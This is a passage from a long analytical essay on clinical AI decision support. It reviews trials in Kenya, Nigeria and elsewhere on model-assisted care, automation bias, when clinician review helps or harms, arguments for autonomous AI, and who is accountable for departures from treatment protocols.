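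Two weeks may be too short to see the harm from some errors. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke. But if AI Consult were preventing that kind of harm, it should already have changed who was diagnosed and treated. The trial found no improvement in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, so a longer follow-up alone probably wouldn't reveal a benefit there.

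The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. Penda had offered the button in 2024 and had given half its clinicians the newer version until four days before enrolment began. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. Some of those clinicians were probably in the trial's comparison group. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve.

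Penda chose GPT-4o, now an old model, over slower reasoning models because clinicians needed a quick answer. A newer model might not improve the red alerts much, since most were already sound. It could help more by catching errors that GPT-4o missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that AI Consult had left green for treatment.

Finally, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a physician rating a good treatment plan may partly have been rating the model's own text. Prescribing changed less than the notes did. Clinicians gave antibiotics correctly about as often with AI Consult as without it. They spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost, so it had some effect on what patients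 received. But Agweyu and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and spending less on antibiotics doesn't necessarily mean better care.

### Asking a physician who examined the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. A physician examined every patient, so the researchers did not have to judge care from notes. Jason Abaluck also led the research on anticoagulants, and his colleagues on this study included a doctor from EHA Clinics, which runs both clinics.

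A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient, wrote a separate plan and provided treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Later, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of an early labelling error, the researchers used only the ratings from the last 491 visits.

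Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans. That share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed medicine or instruction, but the health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

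Three academic physicians, who never met the patients, reviewed the notes for 59 of them. The table shows how the model's help changed each group's ratings of the same plans.

| Rating | Academic physicians, from notes | Physicians who examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | 15.8 points less often | 3.6 points less often |
| Plan risks short-term harm | 12.5 points less often | 5.0 points less often |
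| Plan risks long-term harm | 8.4 points less often | 6.5 points less often |
| Plan is the less harmful of the two | 25.4 points more often | 7.1 points less often |

All the changes in the academic physicians' ratings are statistically significant, but none of those in the examining physicians' ratings are. With only 59 patients, the examining physicians' ratings are compatible with anything from a 13-point drop in errors to a 6-point rise. The patients also aren't typical, because the researchers chose cases where the examining physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans.

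The academic physicians had read the examining physician's notes, all the test results and the health worker's plans. The examining physicians may still have known something that wasn't in the notes.

When the researchers looked through the cases, the disagreement seemed to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's instructions were to treat this as a low priority at these clinics and address it only when there were signs of a severe heart condition. In a sample reply about a woman with a leg joint problem, the model still put her blood pressure reading of 163/107 first. One of its reasons was specific to her: the health worker had planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure.

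The academic physicians seem to have valued this kind of advice more than the examining physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks. Alternatively, the examining physicians may have learned from talking to a patient that treatment was unlikely to work or that the patient had other priorities. The study can't separate these explanations, so the gap between the two groups' ratings doesn't measure the value of unrecorded information.

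### How much better observations helped

Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect of missing information more directly. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's description of the symptoms and examination, kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan, and ran the model again. Another model, GPT-5, then classified whether each recommendation would move the plan closer to or further from the physician's.

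The better description improved the advice on laboratory tests. Per 100 patients, recommendations that brought testing closer to the physician's plan rose from about 37 to 47, and those that moved it further away fell from about 49 to 42. Advice on prescriptions didn't clearly improve. Even with the physician's observations, the model made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

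Incomplete notes explain some of the model's unhelpful advice, but apparently not most of it. The experiment could add only what the physician had written down, so anything the physician noticed but didn't record was still missing. The paper doesn't name the advising model, so it's hard to predict how much a 2026 model would improve on it.

The health workers didn't filter the advice very well. In the original visits, 53% of all the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those they followed.

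Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect standard, so the researchers offered laboratory tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms. In the table, a test counts as unnecessary if the patient had no relevant symptoms or the result was negative.

| Condition | Unnecessary tests: original plan | Unnecessary tests: revised plan | Cases tested: original plan | Cases tested: revised plan |
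|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria (15 cases) | 300 | 278 | 13 | 12 |
| Urinary tract infection (15 cases) | 25 | 38 | 2 | 3 |
| Anaemia (49 cases) | 37 | 60 | 4 | 5 |

The model's help reduced unnecessary malaria tests and increased necessary ones, while the number of cases found barely changed. The loss of one malaria case wasn't really due to the model's advice. The model had advised the health worker to confirm a positive test before giving treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

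The physicians ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, the same number as the health workers did without help. A model whose plans matched the physicians' exactly would also have missed most of the anaemia. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, and they make it less likely that the examining physicians simply failed to recognise good advice.

### Harmful, ignored and unsuitable advice

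In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to press the button. They judged that 99% of the replies fitted local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%), most often because the reply suggested an unsuitable medicine or omitted an important diagnosis. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

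Clinicians at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 58% of those 115 cases, but they adopted advice that would have reduced an existing risk only 22% of the time. The comparison may be misleading. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved the model failing to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to adopt useful advice. The figures may therefore partly reflect clinicians' tendency to keep their original plan. In 62% of visits, they changed nothing in response to the model.

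Some of the model's mistakes concerned local facts that a Kenyan clinician would take for granted. It read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians told Obong’o and colleagues that the model classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic, recommended medicines they couldn't get in Kenya, and gave advice on fluids for dehydration that differed slightly from the national protocol.

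Developers can correct many of these errors once someone reports them, for example by adding a sentence about altitude or a list of available medicines to the prompt. Penda gave the later version more local instructions. Before that happens, clinicians may lose confidence in the tool and ignore its good advice too.

A more serious error is to treat a finding missing from the notes as normal. In one case, the model wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician hadn't recorded anything about dehydration. A reader who trusted the reply might not check. The equivalent mistake for the invented dialysis patient would be to state that her lungs were clear because nobody had mentioned them.

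Clinicians' satisfaction is a poor guide to these problems. Penda's clinicians rated 31% of the earlier version's replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The Nigerian health workers were almost as enthusiastic, but the physicians who examined their patients saw little improvement.

### Recording more of the visit

Speech or video could give a model some of the information clinicians don't type. If the dialysis patient explained what she meant by avoiding intensive care, a microphone would record her words, and a camera could show that she was sitting up and talking easily. Neither would record that her hands were warm unless somebody touched them and said so. In Nigeria, better written observations improved the advice on tests but did not clearly improve the advice on prescriptions, which suggests that recordings would help with some decisions more than others.

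Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician quoted by Michigan Public, suggests that AI could draft notes for a health worker to edit. Researchers would need to judge such a system differently, because notes drafted from a recording would probably be more complete even if the patient's care was the same. Rating only the notes would therefore reveal very little about that care. A better test would compare typed notes with recordings and have a physician examine each patient, as in Kano.

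A recording also contains only what happened during the visit. In Njeri's consultation with the four-month-old boy, the recording would have contained no evidence of a heart murmur until the yellow flag prompted her to listen for one.

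## Whether a supervising clinician adds what the model lacks

Njeri could listen to the boy's heart because she was in the room with him. Hospitals often justify using a model by pointing to someone in her position, a supervising clinician who can change or block its recommendations. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes this clinician as the person "who presumably knows the patient and the health system environment". But a doctor signing orders from another floor may never have met the patient, and even one who has met the patient can replace the model's good advice with something worse.

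### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three numbers:

- m is the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong.
- c is the share of those errors that the clinician corrects.
- h is the share of the model's correct recommendations that the clinician spoils.

The error rate after review is m(1 − c) + (1 − m)h. The first term is the rate of errors the clinician misses, and the second is the rate of new errors the clinician introduces.

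Review by a clinician helps only if the clinician corrects more errors than he or she introduces, as with overriding a formula. In an invented example, a clinician corrects 40% of the model's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000, the clinician corrects 40 errors and introduces 27, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.7%. If a better model is wrong for only 30 patients in 1,000, the same clinician corrects 12 errors and introduces 29, so the error rate rises from 3% to 4.7%. In general, review helps if mc > (1 − m)h, where m is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors the clinician corrects and h is the share of correct answers the clinician spoils. This clinician therefore helps only when the model's error rate is above about 7%.

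Unrecorded information can change both how many of a model's errors a reviewer catches and how many correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly overrides. Suppose a model makes 30 errors, 20 of them because the record omits a fact, such as a dialysis session that ended early. A reviewer who reads only that record might catch 6 errors and wrongly override 10 correct recommendations, leaving 34 errors, 4 more than the model made alone. A doctor who has examined the patients and learned the missing facts might catch those 20 errors and also wrongly override 10 correct recommendations, leaving 20 errors, 10 fewer than the model made alone.

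Extra facts can also mislead. Because the invented dialysis patient's hands are warm, a doctor might withhold fluid she needs, which would raise h. For an unrecorded fact to help, the clinician has to learn it, realise that it affects the recommendation and give it roughly the right weight.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is a serious simplification. A doctor who stops one fatal overdose and orders three needless blood tests has probably done more good than harm.

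### Doctors who were free to ignore the model

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when one's own evidence or reasoning should have led to a different decision. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2026 trial in *NEJM AI*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically.

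In one trial, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Physicians offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those offered error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors affected only those three cases, the gap on them would have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants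 in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so some in the group offered flawed advice never saw the errors.

These results don't directly give a value for c, partly because some physicians never looked at the advice. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A model that is wrong in half of all cases is much worse than any a hospital would buy, and doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully than these did.

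*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested two aids meant to help physicians check a model's advice. In it, 72 physicians with similar training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, whose colour reflected the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

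So the share of errors that clinicians catch isn't fixed. But the warning here came from other models, not from the physicians' knowledge of the patient. Researchers had also written the errors. A second model may spot those more easily than a mistake that several models learned from the same literature.

### A model that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to calculate both c and h. They built CORA, an assistant for skin diseases that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it bases its answer on. In the experiment, CORA ran on the open model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change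 their own answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, worked out from the published counts, compares their final answers with CORA's.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 12.5% of these decisions, and the physicians' final answers were wrong in 17.4%. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but worse than CORA alone. They corrected 34% of its errors (31 of 92) and gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the decisions where it was right (67 of 644). With those values for c and h, review would reduce errors only for a model that was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

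In all 31 corrections, the physician had already chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's. In another 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of those physicians reached the right answer. Reading a wrong answer critically, with its sources attached, was apparently not enough to correct it unless the physician already knew the right one.

Physicians mostly "spoiled" CORA's correct recommendations by sticking with their own wrong answers. In 61 of the 67 decisions where CORA was right and the physician ended up wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer. In the other 6, the physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

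Citations made the physicians more willing to accept CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched in 77% of cases if at least one passage seemed to support CORA, and in 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and in 23 of 25 without it.

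Those last numbers are small, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so any who found it convincing may have judged its sources generously. The results are still a reason for caution about services that cite authoritative documents, because a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing what to do for a particular patient. In the dialysis patient's case, a model could correctly cite the recommendation of 30 ml/kg and still not show whether she should get it.

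Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering alone may explain some of the improvement. Their questions also gave physicians no patient to examine, so the physicians could contribute only their general knowledge of skin disease.

### The same software with different reviewers

Researchers had noticed this pattern before language models became common in medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with software did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the software, the combination beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. Where the software was better, adding people made the results worse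 by about the same amount.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up on different tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the software 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, the software was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81%, and people with the software 90%. The software's error rate was the same on both tasks, so the difference must have come from c and h. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

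This average across experiments doesn't rule out a useful reviewer who is worse than the software overall. A doctor might generally choose treatments less well than a model but still know that this patient's dialysis ended early. In the hotel and bird tasks, people looked at the same review or picture as the software, so they had no extra information.

In more recent work, people have sometimes improved results even without extra information. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study where the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. ICT&health's *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process* attributes such gains to people and models making different mistakes. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that human-AI teams rarely got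 the full benefit of both partners' strengths. Combining independent diagnoses preserves the differences between them, whereas a reviewer who has already read the model's answer may repeat its mistakes.

### The argument for leaving the clinician out

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay that goes much further. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that models working alone will probably provide better care than physicians or physician-AI teams at five tasks:

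- gathering medically relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that agrees with guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

Ezekiel Emanuel, Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow. The oncologist Prasad answers complaints about these interests by saying that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they promote. That is a fair reason to judge the argument by its evidence, though readers should still know who is making it.

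The argument relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' result. If adding people to software that outperforms them makes the results worse, and models keep improving, human review will eventually do harm. Emanuel makes the point informally in Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, saying that the better the AI, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. In the formula, this is correct as long as c and h stay the same. They may change, because doctors who find that a model is almost always right could learn to override it only when they have a decisive reason. Emanuel and colleagues doubt that doctors will learn this. They cite research on algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts and leads people to distrust advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate.

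epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describe the main studies that the essay cites. The last column of the table asks whether the clinicians could have known anything about the patient that the model did not.

| Test | Model | Physicians | Could physicians know more? |
|---|---|---|---|
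| GPT-4, diagnostic reasoning | Median score 92% | 76%, using the same model | No, both worked from written cases |
| o3, 377 complex cases | Right diagnosis first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases | No, they reviewed the same cases |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often | Worked without colleagues, books or internet | No |
| Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | Appropriate treatment in 90% | 37% | Only what they learned from a simulated patient |
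| Voice assistant adjusting insulin | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Yes, these were real patients |

In the first three tests, as in other tests that use written cases, physicians had only the text to work from, so the results can't show what a doctor who has just examined the patient would add. A comment beneath Prasad's reply similarly objects that in studies where models outperform physicians, each case arrived "complete, consistent, and true", so physicians had no false or missing facts to correct.

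The objection doesn't establish that physicians would do better with a real patient. In the study of bleeding patients, doctors had information that the risk score lacked, yet simple rules based on the score led to fewer errors overall. The insulin trial was a success for software, and Emanuel and colleagues are right to cite it. But the right dose of insulin depends largely on blood sugar, which a patient can measure and report every day. Insulin dosing, like weaning from a ventilator, suits software better than the dialysis patient's fluid decision does.

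The fourth task on the list is prescribing treatment that agrees with guidelines, which a model could do perfectly without ever making a justified departure from them. The essay also exempts radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians, and acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Southwick reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's verdict that the claim "remains unproven".

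### Better scores and better care

Sumant Ranji makes a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Health care quality researchers distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Ranji says decades of work have taught them that improvement on measurable processes doesn't necessarily mean better care. Most of the evidence for autonomous AI measures processes. He points to the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which clinicians' notes improved without a clear change in treatment failures.

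He is right to ask for outcomes, but that trial is hard to use as evidence against Emanuel and colleagues because it tested a model advising clinicians, the arrangement they criticise. The demand for outcomes also applies to human review. A hospital that requires a doctor's signature on every draft should be able to show that patients do better because of the requirement, and the experiments with planted errors and exam questions don't show that.

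The American Medical Association, which represents physicians and so has an interest in the matter, holds that physicians must stay in the loop. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes its chief executive, John Whyte, asking whether anyone having chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, which is a reason to offer them a doctor, but their preference isn't evidence of whether a doctor or a model would make fewer mistakes.

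### Losing the skill to review

A clinician may also correct a smaller share of a model's errors over time. Suppose that after some years of relying on the model, the clinician from the first example corrects only 20% of its errors instead of 40%, and still changes 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the error rate after review would be 10.7%, so review that once reduced errors would now slightly increase them, even though the model hadn't changed.

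The usual evidence for the worry that AI assistance erodes clinicians' own skills is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. According to Medical Economics, endoscopists exposed to AI assistance became less proficient themselves. Finding growths on a screen is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats many times a day. Deciding how much fluid to give involves more deliberate reasoning, which might fade more slowly, or less noticeably because mistakes take longer to show. The colonoscopy result is a good reason to measure such losses elsewhere, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

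Patients don't always suffer when doctors lose a skill. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Years later, he says, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it. This comparison is encouraging if the model takes over a task completely, but less so if the doctor still has to catch the model's mistakes, because that requires the skill that is fading. Emanuel himself tells Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

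Students may never acquire the skill. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students who hadn't started clinical placements benefited most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but didn't seem able to tell when it was helping and when it was misleading them. If skilled intuition requires practice with quick feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argue, a trainee who always sees the model's answer first gets less practice at forming a judgement. Emanuel and colleagues treat loss of skill as another reason to expect AI to pull ahead of doctors. A hospital that still needs human reviewers could equally take it as a reason to have doctors regularly work through cases without AI.

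### The clinician decides first

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. One way to protect a clinician's independent judgement is therefore to ask for it before showing the model's answer. AI Consult works roughly like this, since the clinical officer types an entry before the model comments on it.

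Deferring more to the model can help if the model is good. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the system then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. With only their usual resources, they scored 75%. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the score of either group using it.

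In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, using the same cases, physicians with ordinary GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone (76% compared with 92%). The smaller gap in the new trial suggests that how physicians work with the model affects the result, so Emanuel and colleagues' prediction shouldn't rest too heavily on the earlier trial. But physicians in the new trial still didn't improve on the model. When they answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

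When physicians went first, the model's second opinion also wasn't independent, because they typed in their own diagnoses before it gave its analysis. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. A hospital could fix this by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the physician's diagnoses, and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

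For the dialysis patient, deciding first means a doctor has to examine her before reading any recommendation. This gives the doctor the best chance of learning that her hands are warm. It also takes the most time, and it doesn't stop the doctor from keeping a mistaken plan afterwards, as many of Chanda and colleagues' physicians did.

### The model drafts and the clinician signs

Signing a draft is quicker, which makes it attractive but also makes it a weaker check. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to a cursory approval. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who adds that rushed care is most common where money is shortest. Clinics with few doctors, which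 may gain the most from a model, may therefore also have the least time to check its work.

Disagreeing with a draft can also be more work than signing it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Agreeing with the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but to disagree, the doctor has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient. This extra work probably discourages unfounded changes as well as good ones, so it would lower both c and h. Whether patients benefit then depends on how often the tool is wrong.

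*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen) sets out four conditions for effective review: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A reviewer could meet all four and still know nothing about the dialysis patient beyond her record. Contact with the patient, or with someone who has just seen her, should be a fifth condition.

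A doctor can use what they learn from that contact without overriding the model. Suppose the model drafts an order for 2,100 ml and the doctor has learned that Tuesday's session ended an hour early. The doctor could change the volume, or add the fact to the record and ask the model for a new draft. The research on formulas supports adding the fact, because people tend to be better at noticing things than at combining them consistently. This may not always help, since better observations clearly improved only some of the model's advice in the Nigerian clinics.

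### The model refers only some patients

In a third arrangement, the model handles most patients and sends the rest to a clinician. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* gives the example of Doctronic, a company whose chatbot discusses symptoms, suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers people to a video or phone appointment with a physician.

The formula shows why this could work better than reviewing everyone. The table again uses the invented model that is wrong for 30 patients in 1,000, with a clinician who corrects 40% of its errors and changes 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

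| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Clinician reviews everyone | 12 | 29 | 47 |
| Model refers 100 patients, including 20 of its 30 errors | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| Model refers 100 patients at random | 1 | 3 | 32 |

Selective referral helps here because the model is wrong for 20% of the patients the clinician sees, instead of 3%. With only a tenth of the patients to review, the clinician would also have more time for each, which might raise c.

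Supervision depends on the model referring the right people to the clinician. Many models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are right, and some mistakes recur each time a model answers the same question, so asking again doesn't reveal them. There is also little direct evidence on dividing work this way. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned people and software separate parts of a task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than people or software alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

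Hospitals could use fixed rules as well as the model's confidence to decide which patients to refer to a doctor. For example, a rule could refer every dialysis patient with suspected sepsis. That rule would catch the invented patient if her record says she is on dialysis. It would miss a patient whose reason for an exception isn't in the record, and nothing would prompt the model to refer that patient either.

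## Who answers for a departure from the protocol

Suppose a model orders 1,000 ml of fluid for the invented dialysis patient instead of the 2,100 ml the protocol requires, and she gets much worse overnight. Her daughter asks why she got less, and may also want compensation or assurance that it won't happen to the next patient. A more accurate model would make such cases rarer, but its accuracy wouldn't determine who has to answer the families.

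### The argument from accountability

In October 2026, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They accept that it already matches or beats doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases. Their argument, as UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises it, has four premises:

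- Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, so it has no single correct answer.
- Departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, because many real patients differ from those in the trials or want something different from treatment.
- Someone must answer for the departure.
- A clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

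The premise about risk fits the dialysis patient well, because better studies wouldn't settle which risk she should take. It fits an insulin dose less well, because doctors largely agree on the target blood sugar. Where there is a real choice between risks, it belongs to the patient, who has to live with the result. The dialysis patient may need a doctor to explain the options and find out what she means by avoiding intensive care, but the decision is still hers. Doctors also don't always protect a patient's choice. The Oregon team, for example, set aside a woman's written orders because a bystander asked for everything possible.

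The premise that departures are often justified is hard to defend. A committee found no justifiable reason for 80% of the blood pressure deviations it reviewed, and the researchers who studied anticoagulants reached opposite conclusions depending on what they assumed about bleeding. But the argument doesn't need departures to be justified often, since even one justified departure raises the question of who answers for it. The question also arises when a doctor follows the protocol. Giving the dialysis patient the full 2,100 ml is a decision too, and if her lungs fill with fluid, her daughter deserves an explanation just as much.

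Answering for a departure from the protocol can mean explaining the decision, accepting discipline, paying compensation or changing how things are done. A hospital can do most of this. Hospitals already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for defective devices, although neither made the decision at the bedside. The need for someone to answer therefore shows that some person or institution must be liable, but not that a human must make the judgement.

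Explaining a departure is the hardest part to hand over to a model. The daughter can ask a doctor what they noticed and why it mattered. A model can generate a plausible reason for almost any order, but that reason may have little to do with how it chose the order. Clinicians' explanations are incomplete too, and a hospital could test a model in a way it can't test a doctor. If the hospital had kept the exact record the model received, it could rerun the model with one fact changed, such as the heart failure, and see whether the volume changed.

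The premise about having a stake is a claim about behaviour, so researchers could test it. It's plausible that a GP who expects to see a patient for another ten years takes more care over a treatment the patient might hate. But a personal stake can also make doctors' decisions worse. One of the Oregon physicians said that doctors have to ignore the patient's form because the relative at the bedside will sue. The Tanzanian clinicians overdiagnosed malaria partly because they thought missing it was indefensible. These clinicians did reason differently because they might have to answer for the result, and their patients were probably worse off.

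A model faces no consequences for its mistakes, but its developer and the hospital can, and they can change the model or stop using it. Their incentive to prevent injuries is weaker than a doctor's when prevention costs more than compensation. For example, if referring more patients to a doctor would cost a company $2 million a year and prevent injuries for which it would otherwise pay $1 million in compensation, the company would save money by letting the injuries happen. A doctor with one patient in front of them is less likely to think like that. Liability may therefore not be enough without a regulator who can set a minimum standard.

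### When the clinician only signs

In Parsons and Rodman's view, a clinician owns a decision only if they have thought it through and have something at stake in the result. A doctor who signs the model's draft from another floor has a stake, because patients can sue. But the doctor may have done very little reasoning, and in that case they don't own the decision by this standard.

The signature might still satisfy a court. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their thyroid example, a doctor who overrides the tool's warning risks liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. The doctor didn't build the tool and usually can't see how it reached its answer.

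A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. A doctor who has examined the dialysis patient could answer for ignoring something she said. The developer could answer for a model that misread her record, and the hospital for giving the doctor 30 seconds to check the order. Courts would find this harder to apply than a rule that whoever signs is responsible, but that rule gives developers and hospitals little reason to improve.

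The American Medical Association published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession. Clinical judgement here includes handling uncertainty, balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals, which together cover most of what a clinician adds to a protocol.

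The association asserts that technology alone can't provide accountability but gives no argument for this claim. It accepts that individual tasks will move to technology, other professionals or patients, and wants physicians to help decide which ones. Doctors know the work, but they also have an interest in how much of it stays with them. The framework never mentions legal liability. When it came out, Axios noted that the question of who pays for AI errors remained largely unaddressed.

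Ezekiel Emanuel, who argued in JAMA that autonomous AI will outperform doctors at several tasks, told Southwick that liability has to be resolved before hospitals widely adopt such AI. He also thinks people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine".

### Rules that rely on the clinician's review

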